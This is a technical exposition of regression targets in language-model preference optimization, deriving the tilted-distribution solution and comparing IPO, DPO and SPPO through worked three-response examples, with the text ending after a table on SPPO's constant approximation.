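# Regression targets in preference optimization: binary labels, estimated win rates and reward scores

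## The squared loss and the policy it is meant to produce

A pretrained language model continues text. To make it answer questions the way people want, developers train it further on comparisons, a process called preference optimization. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a judge preferred, where the judge may be a person or another model. The older form of preference optimization, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives a single response a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well.

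Several newer methods replace the second stage with something close to ordinary regression. They take a number that expresses how good a response is, called the regression target, and adjust the language model until the change in its log-probabilities matches that number, with the squared difference as the loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a 1 or a 0 to record which response won. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) uses an estimated win rate, and REBEL and reward distillation use differences between reward-model scores. The policy that each target should produce depends on an objective that predates all of these methods.

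### The objective and its solution

A policy π is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy π_ref is the model that training starts from. Fix one prompt, so that the formulas can leave it out, and let s(y) be the score of response y. The objective is to find the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

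The KL divergence is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge, so β > 0 sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

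The problem has an exact solution. Divide the objective by β, which does not move its maximum, and collect everything under one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{s(y)}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing by its sum Z makes it one:

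$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of π\*, the whole expression equals log Z − KL(π‖π\*). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. So π\* is the unique best policy, and any other policy π falls short of the best attainable value by exactly β·KL(π‖π\*). The policy π\* is called the tilted distribution because it is the reference policy tilted towards high scores.

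For example, suppose the prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 4, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. At β = 2, the factors e^{s/β} are about 7.39, 1.65 and 1, so the tilted distribution is about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Always answering A gives a reward of 4 but has a KL divergence of log 3 ≈ 1.10 from the reference, so its net value is about 4 − 2(1.10) = 1.80. The net value is 2.42 for the tilted distribution and 1.67 for the reference policy.

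### From probabilities to a regression

Taking logarithms of the tilted distribution gives the equation behind all the squared-loss methods:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{s(y)}{\beta}-\log Z.$$

The left side is the log-ratio of y, and log Z is the log-partition term, which depends on the scores of all the responses. A response therefore gains probability when its score is high compared with the alternatives. In the example, B has a positive reward, but its s/β is only 0.5 and log Z is about 1.21, so its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.16.

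That is also the practical difficulty, because Z is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different responses of a hundred tokens each. But log Z is the same number for every response to a given prompt, so subtracting one log-ratio from another removes it. Write h(y, y′) for the log-ratio of y minus the log-ratio of y′, the log-ratio gap. At the optimum,

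$$h^*(y,y')=\frac{s(y)-s(y')}{\beta}.$$

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) derives its loss this way. It starts with the squared difference between the two sides of the single-response equation, which contains the partition function, and then switches to pairs of responses to eliminate it.

Working with gaps loses no information as long as the comparisons link all the responses. The gaps then determine every log-ratio up to a shared constant, and the constant follows because probabilities sum to one. If no comparison includes C, the fit only requires A to be e^{1.5} ≈ 4.5 times as likely as B, and C can have any probability below one. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) construct a three-response case like this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced IPO. They also prove that their loss has a unique minimizer when the compared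 responses are exactly those to which the reference gives positive probability.

### What a squared loss recovers

Regression targets are rarely fixed numbers. Show B and C to a hundred judges and perhaps 73 will prefer B, so the label for that pair is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0. Which value does the fit settle on? Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, derives the textbook answer by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction m for a random target T:

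$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T-m)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[T]-m\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(T).$$

Only the first term contains m, and it is smallest at m = E[T]. The same argument applies to each input separately, so a squared loss with unlimited data and an unrestricted predictor recovers the conditional mean of the target. The mean of a binary label is a probability because, as *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) notes, the probability of a yes-or-no event is the expectation of its indicator. The fit for B against C would therefore be 0.73, although no single label takes that value. An absolute-error loss would instead recover the median, which is 1.

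The variance term, which is the target variance of the pair, adds a constant to the loss, so it does not change where the minimum is, but it does matter when data is limited. Shalizi gives the typical squared error of an average of n independent observations as Var(T)/n. For B against C, the variance is about 0.20, so an average of ten labels tends to miss the true value of 0.73 by about 0.14.

A policy's log-ratio gaps cannot be set independently for each pair, because h(A, C) must equal h(A, B) + h(B, C). Reward differences add up in the same way (4 = 3 + 1), so a policy can match all of them at once. Preference probabilities generally do not. When the conditional means do not add up, no policy fits every pair, and the squared loss selects the policy whose gaps come closest on average over the pairs in the data. The result is then a compromise that has to be worked out, not simply the conditional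 mean.

### Bradley-Terry and DPO

To connect rewards with recorded preferences, most of this literature uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ as

$$p(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Only reward differences matter, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. In the example, the model gives A a probability of 0.953 of beating B and 0.982 of beating C. It gives B a probability of 0.731 of beating C, which is where the 73 judges came from. Unlike reward differences, the margins by which these probabilities exceed one half don't add. A's margin over B is 0.45 and B's margin over C is 0.23, which sum to 0.68, but A's margin over C is only 0.48.

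Bradley-Terry is a stronger assumption than a consistent ranking. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe a judge who prefers the first of three responses to the second with probability 0.6 and the second to the third with probability 0.7. Under Bradley-Terry, the judge must then prefer the first to the third with probability of about 0.778.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, combines this model with the log-ratio equation. They solve the equation for the reward, insert the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where log Z cancels, and fit the policy by maximum likelihood. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the loss is

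$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The DPO loss uses the same log-ratio gap as the squared losses but has no target value for it. On a pair where one response always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β, whereas a squared loss has its minimum at a finite gap. If Bradley-Terry holds and data are unlimited, DPO produces the tilted distribution with the reward as score. *FestDPO* (2026) calls this the reward-tilted distribution, and we call it the "reward tilt" from here on.

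### Two candidates for the intended policy

The objective allows s(y) to be any score, and win rate is a serious alternative to reward, so a policy that departs from the reward tilt is not necessarily in error. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) observe in *InfAlign* that developers typically judge RLHF by win rate, meaning how often the trained model's response beats one from the starting model. If that is the measure, s(y) might as well be the win rate itself, defined as the probability that y beats a response drawn at random from some opponent distribution. The resulting tilted distribution is the win-rate tilt, which is the goal Azar and colleagues set for IPO.

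If the opponent is the uniform reference policy, it draws A, B or C with equal probability. Matching a response against itself counts as half a win, so A's win rate is (0.5 + 0.953 + 0.982)/3 ≈ 0.81.

| Response | Reward | Win rate against uniform opponent | Reward tilt at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| B | 1 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The win rates in the middle column depend on two conventions. The first is that they include comparisons of a response with itself. Excluding these would make every difference between win rates 1.5 times as large with three responses, but the effect usually disappears with the vast number available to a language model. The second is that the table uses graded probabilities, as Azar and colleagues do, so B takes 0.73 of a win from C. Balashankar and colleagues give the whole win to the response with the higher reward, however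 small the margin, which would change the column to 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17.

The win-rate tilt is much flatter than the reward tilt at the same β. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at β = 2 no response can gain more than a factor of e^{0.5} ≈ 1.65 on another, whereas the reward tilt moves A ahead of B by a factor of 4.5. Lowering β does not make the two tilts match. Setting β to about 0.26 in the win-rate tilt reproduces the factor of 4.5, but it makes B 1.89 times as likely as C, compared with 1.65 times under the reward tilt. The reward gap between A and B is three times the gap between B and C, but the win-rate gap is only about 2.4 times as large, because a response that already wins almost every comparison can raise its win rate only slightly.

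Zhang and Ranganath come close to proving that preference data cannot decide which goal is right. They set two conditions for a measure of model quality based only on comparison data. For one response against one opponent, it should rise with the preference probability. Over many prompts, responses and opponents, it should weight each comparison by how often it occurs. The only measures that meet both conditions are averages of some increasing function of the preference probability, and the conditions do not determine the function or the opponent. Using the probability itself gives the win rate, while using its log-odds gives, under Bradley-Terry, the expected reward up to a constant. The choice of opponent affects only that constant, so it does not change the reward tilt. It does change the win-rate tilt, where the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.39 to 0.25 against an opponent that always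 answers C.

Under Bradley-Terry the disagreement is mild, since both scores rank the responses alike and both tilts put all their probability on A as β goes to zero. Outside Bradley-Terry the two scores can rank responses differently. For example, against two equally likely opponents, one response might win with probabilities 0.99 and 0.4, and another with probability 0.8 against each. The second has the higher win rate (0.80 against 0.70), but the first has the higher average log-odds (2.1 against 1.4) because log-odds rise steeply as a probability approaches 1.

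The win rate is still well defined in such cases because, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out, its definition does not need Bradley-Terry. "The reward" is harder to define, because no reward function reproduces the preferences. It is usually taken to mean the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward, and Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF still share an optimum under that reading, provided a best fit exists. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), how much the failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption limits DPO remains less studied.

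## What binary labels lead to in IPO

The win-rate tilt depends on the win rate of every response, but preference datasets rarely contain win rates. A typical record holds a single label showing which of two responses one judge preferred on one occasion. IPO reaches the win-rate tilt from such labels without first estimating win rates. Azar and colleagues derive IPO from a general objective that also covers RLHF and DPO.

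### The ΨPO objective and the identity choice

Let μ be the distribution that produces the responses for comparison, which may be the reference policy or some other model. Let Ψ be any non-decreasing function of a preference probability. The Ψ-preference optimization (ΨPO) objective is to find the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

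Averaging over y′ gives each response y a score, g(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))], so the solution is the tilted distribution with g as its score. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and Bradley-Terry holds, then g(y) equals the reward minus a constant. ΨPO then has the same solution as RLHF and DPO, which is the distribution tilted by the reward.

Azar and colleagues object to the log-odds because they have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much log-odds as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91, and a response that always wins has an infinite score. No finite β can hold the policy near the reference against an infinite score. A bounded Ψ avoids this, and IPO uses the simplest one, the identity Ψ(q) = q. The score is then w(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[p(y ≻ y′)], the win rate of y against μ, and the log-ratio gap at the optimum is

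$$h^*(y,y')=\frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}.$$

This is a system of equations, one for each pair of responses, with the policy as the unknown. Azar and colleagues turn it into a single least-squares problem:

$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h(y,y')-\frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The win-rate tilt makes every term zero, so it minimizes L. But computing L requires the win rates, which a dataset with one or two comparisons per response cannot provide.

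### Replacing win rates with labels

Let I be the label for an ordered pair, equal to 1 if the judge preferred y to y′ and 0 otherwise. The loss that IPO actually uses puts I where the difference in win rates stood:

$$L_{\mathrm{label}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h(y,y')-\frac{I}{\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Regressing on binary labels gives the same loss as regressing on win-rate differences, up to a constant, provided that y and y′ are independent draws from μ. This holds even though the label can be a badly biased estimate of the win-rate difference on a particular pair. In the three-response example of the previous section, the label for A against B averages 0.953, while their win rates against a uniform μ differ by only 0.385.

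To prove it, write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of y, so that h(y, y′) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′), and expand both squares. Both contain the same E[h²], and both end in a term without the policy. Only the cross-terms remain, so the claim comes down to

$$\mathbb{E}[h\,I]=\mathbb{E}\big[h\,(w(y)-w(y'))\big].$$

On the left side, hold y fixed. Its opponent still comes from μ, because the draws are independent, so the label averages w(y). If y′ is fixed instead, the label averages 1 − w(y′). Hence

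$$\mathbb{E}[h\,I]=\mathbb{E}[\ell(y)\,w(y)]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y')\,(1-w(y'))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\ell(y)\,(2w(y)-1)\big].$$

The last step uses the fact that y and y′ have the same distribution. On the right side, multiplying out gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(y)-\ell(y'))(w(y)-w(y'))\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(y)\,w(y)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[w(y)].$$

Because y and y′ are independent, the average of ℓ(y)w(y′) is the product of the averages, E[ℓ(y)]E[w(y′)]. The average win rate E[w(y)] is one half, because every comparison between two draws from μ has exactly one winner. The right side is therefore also E[ℓ(y)(2w(y) − 1)], which completes the proof.

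The leftover constant is (½ − 2Var(w))/β², where the variance is over responses drawn from μ. In the three-response example, it is about 0.39/β². The label loss equals this constant even when the policy is exactly the win-rate tilt, so a training loss well above zero does not indicate a poor fit.

The substitution works only when Ψ is linear, as the identity is. A label is either 0 or 1, so it can contribute only Ψ(0) or Ψ(1), and the average of these values is linear in p even when Ψ is not. For the log-odds, both values are infinite. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) also note in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that the equality follows from IPO's choice of score and does not hold for rewards in general.

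### The usual form of the loss

Datasets record a winner y_w and a loser y_l, with no order between them. Azar and colleagues enter each record twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with label 0, which also lowers the variance of the loss. Since h(y_l, y_w) = −h(y_w, y_l), the average of the two terms is

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h-\tfrac1\beta\right)^2+h^2\right]=\left(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\tfrac{1}{4\beta^2},\qquad h=h(y_w,y_l).$$

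Dropping the constant leaves the form in which most papers present IPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The target 1/(2β) is thus the midpoint between 1/β for a win and 0 for a loss.

Azar and colleagues consider the simplest case, with two responses, a judge that always prefers y₁, and a uniform reference policy and μ. Each response is counted as beating itself half the time, so y₁ has a win rate of 3/4 and y₂ has 1/4. IPO then sets the difference between their log-probabilities to 0.5/β, which gives y₁ a probability of σ(0.5/β). That is about 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO sends the probability to 1 at every β, because its loss keeps falling as the log-probability difference grows.

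This matters even when the true preference is not unanimous, because many datasets have only one labelled pair per prompt, which makes the observed frequency always 0 or 1. Hu and colleagues prove that, with such data, IPO's minimizer still moves between the reference policy and a deterministic policy as β varies, whereas DPO's minimizer no longer depends on the reference. They add that DPO-trained models do stay closer to the reference at higher β in practice, which they attribute to early stopping and similar constraints on training.

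### Averaging, then projecting

Rho (2025) writes in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that IPO sets the same target margin, 1/(2β), for every preference pair, which amplifies the signal from close pairs and dampens it for easy ones. This description is accurate for a single record, and also for the fit when each pair has one label and the model is flexible enough to match every pair separately. With unlimited data, the outcome is different.

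The labels average out first. If y beats y′ with probability p, the recorded target for h(y, y′) is +1/(2β) with probability p and −1/(2β) otherwise. Its mean is

$$\frac{p}{2\beta}-\frac{1-p}{2\beta}=\frac{p-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

With two responses there is only one log-ratio gap, so the fit matches this mean exactly and the choice of μ has no effect. With three or more, the fit generally can't match all the means at once. The log-ratio gap between responses A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, but preference probabilities minus one half generally don't add up this way.

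The squared loss then settles the conflict by projection. Among all tables of gaps that some set of single-response log-ratios could produce, it finds the one closest to the table of means, weighting each pair by μ(y)μ(y′). Setting the derivative with respect to ℓ(y) to zero gives

$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\big(\ell(y)-\ell(y')\big)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\frac{p(y\succ y')-\frac12}{\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell(y)-\bar\ell=\frac{w(y)-\frac12}{\beta},$$

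where ℓ̄ is the average log-ratio under μ. Subtracting the equation for y′ from the equation for y returns the win-rate gap. Win rates appear because, at the best fit, each response's average gap against all its opponents has to be right, even though its gap against any particular opponent may be wrong.

The three-response example shows how large these errors are. Setting β = 0.275 makes the gap between A and C in the win-rate tilt equal to 2, the same as in the reward tilt at β = 2.

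| Pair | Preference probability | Mean target, (p − ½)/β | Gap that IPO fits | Gap in the reward tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.953 | 1.65 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| A over C | 0.982 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

No pair's fitted gap equals the mean of its targets. The means for A–B and B–C add up to 2.49, but the mean for A–C is 1.75. The projection spreads this discrepancy of about 0.73 equally over the three pairs, lowering the A–B and B–C gaps by 0.24 each and raising the A–C gap by 0.24. This puts the A–C gap above 1/(2β) = 1.82, the target in every individual record. With a uniform reference, the resulting probabilities are 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, against 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 for the reward tilt. The difference is small but in the direction Rho describes, with a wider gap than the reward difference implies for the close pair B–C and a narrower one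 for the easier pair A–B.

Statisticians knew this projection well before language models. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) splits any table of pairwise comparisons into a part that comes from single-item scores and an inconsistent remainder orthogonal to it. When every pair has equal weight, the scores agree with the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival ranked below it. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) proves the corresponding result for IPO. If n judges each rank m responses, and pairs and judges are sampled uniformly, the minimizer is the reference policy times exp(B(y)/(βmn)), renormalized, where B(y) is the Borda score. With 1,000 judges in the example, A would get about 1,935 points, B 778 and C 287.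 Dividing the differences between these scores by mn = 3,000 gives the win-rate gaps.

Holliday and colleagues also propose a variant, Borda-IPO, which counts the Borda scores in one pass over the dataset and regresses the gaps on differences between those scores. Because the targets are score differences, the targets for A over B and B over C sum to the target for A over C, so a single policy can match them all.

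### How the choice of comparisons changes the result

Since the win rates are against μ, the policy depends on which responses the developer collects for comparison. Under Bradley-Terry, this choice affects the gaps between responses but not their ranking. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that IPO keeps the order of the responses under every sampling distribution if preferences get stronger with distance in the ranking, a condition that Bradley-Terry satisfies.

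Outside that condition, the fit can even order a pair against the majority preference. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, while B always beats C. Against a uniform μ, B has a win rate of 0.63 and A only 0.57, so IPO raises B above A although most judges prefer A to B. Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal, since B does have the higher win rate. A moves ahead only if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses. Chen and colleagues show that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees the top place to a response that beats every other one head to head. For any particular set of preferences with such a response, some distribution puts it first, but finding that distribution requires knowing something about the preferences beforehand.

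Sampling better responses more often can also make the policy more concentrated. If μ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead of one third each, the win-rate gap between A and B grows from 0.385 to 0.432. Chen and colleagues prove that such a shift widens the gap between two responses when the better one's advantage is at least as large against strong opponents as it is on average. B's advantage over C doesn't meet this condition, because both lose almost every comparison with A, and the gap between B and C shrinks from 0.164 to 0.110. The concentrating effect compounds when the trained policy supplies the next round's responses.

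All of this assumes that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ. Discarding pairs of identical responses does no harm, since their gap is zero under any policy and, as Hu and colleagues point out, they add only a constant to the loss. IPO's win rates therefore include half a win for each response against itself, even when the data contain no such comparison. But the equality of the two losses generally fails if a dataset pairs the best of several candidates with the worst, or always compares one model's answer with another's, because such a dataset does not weight pairs by μ(y)μ(y′).

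In an extreme case, the dataset compares A with B and B with C but never A with C. The two remaining means cannot conflict, so the fit matches both exactly. At β = 0.275, the gap from A to C is 2.49 instead of 2.00, which makes A 12 times as likely as C under a uniform reference, compared with 7.4 times under the win-rate tilt. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) describes the same limit for voting data, where the Borda count needs complete and balanced comparisons and least squares extends it to data that are neither. The fit is still well defined in such cases, but its scores need not be win rates against the mix of responses in the data. Here, the fitted gaps correspond to win rates against B alone.

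### Why papers print different targets

Papers write IPO's target as 1/(2β), 1/β, 1/2 or 1. The minimizers have the same form, but β does not always refer to the same quantity. In the table, b is the parameter as each paper prints it, h is the winner's gap over the loser except in the first row, and the last column converts b to the β of the ΨPO objective.

| Loss as printed | Target for the gap | β in the ΨPO objective |
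|---|---|---|
| (h − I/b)², ordered pairs | 1/b for a win, 0 for a loss | b |
| (h − 1/(2b))² | 1/(2b) | b |
| (bh − 1/2)² | 1/(2b) | b |
| (bh − 1)² | 1/b | b/2 |
| (h − b/2)² | b/2 | 1/b |

Azar and colleagues use the top two forms, with τ for b. The form with 1/2 comes from *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025), which treats preference optimization as classification and IPO as a method that labels every winner with the same probability, σ(1/2) ≈ 0.62. This form equals b² times the one above it, so the minimizer is the same, but at b = 0.1 the gradients are a hundred times smaller.

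The version with 1 comes from *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which codes a win as +1 and a loss as −1, as is common in binary classification, and fits a reward difference to that code. The average code for a pair is 2p − 1, which is twice the margin over one half. With these labels, the fitted reward is twice the win rate up to an additive constant, although the paper describes it as the win rate up to an additive constant. The paper's parameter therefore has to be halved for use in Azar and colleagues' form. Copying b = 0.1 unchanged would reduce the target from 10 to 5 and regularize twice as strongly as intended. Chen and colleagues, in the last row, use the inverse convention, where a larger parameter means weaker regularization.

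In every version, the parameter does nothing except set the scale of the gaps. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes this explicit for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in a parameter vector θ up to normalization. IPO is then ordinary linear regression, with the solution

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\mathbf{1},$$

where each row of X holds the winner's features minus the loser's, and **1** is a column of ones. Halving β doubles θ̂ and leaves its direction unchanged.

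### When the minimizer is unique

Azar and colleagues' uniqueness theorem assumes that μ and the reference policy have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to exactly the same responses. Among policies with that support, the win-rate tilt is the only local or global minimum of L. The label loss differs from L by a constant, so it has the same unique minimum.

The proof writes the policy in terms of logits s(y), unrestricted numbers that become probabilities through exponentiation and normalization. L is a quadratic function of the logits, and its second-order part is

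$$\sum_{y,y'}\mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)^2.$$

This sum is positive unless all the logits are equal, so L curves upward in every direction except the one that adds the same number to every logit. That shift does not change the policy, because normalization cancels it. The argument assumes the logits can be adjusted freely, so it does not rule out local minima in the weights of a neural network.

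The support condition fails in ordinary datasets, where a prompt may come with just two responses. Asadi and colleagues stress that one pair gives only one equation for two probabilities. Suppose the reference gives the winner 0.02 and the loser 0.01, and β = 0.5, so that the target gap is 1. Any policy that makes the winner 2e ≈ 5.4 times as likely as the loser has zero loss. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.074 satisfy this, and so do 0.001 and 0.00018, although in the second case the winner is twenty times less likely than before training. Asadi and colleagues trace a known fault of DPO-style training to this freedom, which is that the probability of preferred responses sometimes falls.

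A real language model also cannot represent every policy. The label loss and L still differ by the same constant for every policy it can represent, so labels can still replace win rates. However, L and the ΨPO objective can have different best policies among those the model can represent. Minimizing L gives the policy whose gaps are closest to the win-rate gaps on average over pairs from μ, while optimizing the ΨPO objective gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from the win-rate tilt.

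Tang and colleagues measured a related mismatch while training on a summarization dataset with the squared loss. They tracked the KL divergence from the reference and the quantity that the loss keeps small, the average squared gap on the dataset's pairs. The two rose together at large β but were less closely related at small β, when the policy moved far from the reference. Even where they rose together, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30, while the squared gap ranged from about 0.03 to 3. In practice, IPO's β therefore limits the KL divergence only indirectly.

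## What estimated win rates lead to in self-play training

IPO does not compute win rates, because the binary labels average out to the right values. A developer with a preference model, which takes two responses and gives the probability that the first is better, can estimate win rates directly. The language model generates several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them with each other, and each response's average result estimates its win rate. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) fits log-ratios to these estimates. In each round of this method, called SPPO, the policy from the previous round serves as the reference policy and generates the responses for the preference model to compare.

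### From a game to a regression

SPPO starts from a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy to make its responses win as often as possible against the other's. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. An equilibrium exists even when preferences are cyclic, with most judges preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

A standard algorithm for finding such equilibria is the multiplicative-weights update, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed in the 1990s. Let π_t be the policy in round t and w_t(y) the win rate of y against responses from π_t. The next policy is

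$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,w_t(y)}}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta\,w_t(y)}\big].$$

This is the win-rate tilt with β = 1/η, where π_t serves as both the reference policy and the opponent. Taking logarithms gives the log-ratio that the new policy should have:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=\eta\,w_t(y)-\log Z_t.$$

IPO would now subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another, which removes log Z_t. SPPO keeps the equation for a single response and approximates both terms on the right. For the win rate, it samples K responses y_1, …, y_K from π_t and averages the preference model's probabilities:

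$$\hat w(y_i)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y_i\succ y_k).$$

For log Z_t it substitutes the constant η/2. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\Big(\hat w(y)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^{2}\right].$$

Training should raise the probability of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lower the probability of those that win fewer. Wu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt (K = 5), trained for three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each, and estimated win rates with PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters.

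### Where repeated rounds lead

One exact round produces a win-rate tilt, but many rounds do not. At a fixed point every log-ratio is zero, so every response the policy can produce must have a win rate of one half against it. In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards 4, 1 and 0, each round multiplies the odds of A over B by at least e^{0.25η}, whatever the current policy, so the policy ends up always answering A. A smaller η only slows this down, because the reference policy moves with training and nothing holds the model near its starting point.

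Wu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem in the general case for the averaged policy π̄_T, which picks one of the T rounds at random and answers with that round's policy. If η is proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of π̄_T is at most of order 1/√T. The duality gap here is twice the amount by which a policy's win rate against its strongest opponent falls short of one half, so it is zero at an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that every regression is solved exactly, with the true win rates and the true log Z_t, and it does not cover the version with η/2.

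The average matters because the individual policies need not converge. Since the exponential function is convex,

$$\log Z_t\;\ge\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}[w_t(y)]=\frac{\eta}{2},$$

where the last step holds because a policy beats itself half the time. Now take circular preferences whose equilibrium π° gives every response some probability. Such a π° wins exactly half the time against any policy, and substituting the update into the KL divergence gives

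$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\|\pi_{t+1})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\|\pi_t)+\log Z_t-\frac{\eta}{2}.$$

So each exact round moves the policy further from the equilibrium, even though the average policy over the rounds approaches it. The experiments use the last policy rather than the average.

They also use a much larger η than the theorem allows for. The proof rests on an inequality that holds for every opponent π, where P(π̄_T ≻ π) is the averaged policy's win rate against π:

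$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta}}{2\eta}\;\le\;P(\bar\pi_T\succ\pi)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_1)}{\eta T}.$$

At η = 0.1, the averaged policy is guaranteed a win rate of about 47.6% after enough rounds. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, which lowers the guaranteed win rate to about 0.05%.

### Testing the constant

The target in the SPPO loss can differ from the exact log-ratio for three reasons. The K responses are only a sample of the possible opponents, the preference model's comparisons may be wrong, and the loss replaces log Z_t with η/2, which may be far from it. Unless all win rates are equal, the third error remains even when they are estimated perfectly. It makes every target too high by the same amount, because log Z_t is never below η/2.

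The table shows the effect on the three-response example, where π_t is uniform and the true win rates are 0.81, 0.43 and 0.26. The last column gives the policy that minimizes the SPPO loss among policies whose probabilities sum to one.

| η | Response | Exact log-ratio | SPPO target | Exact probability | Probability SPPO fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 2 | B | −0.26 | −0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
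| 2 | C | −0.59 | −0.48 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 10 | A | 1.07 | 3.12 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 10 | B | −2.78 | −0.74 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 10 | C | −4.42 | −2.38 | 0.004 | 0.03 |

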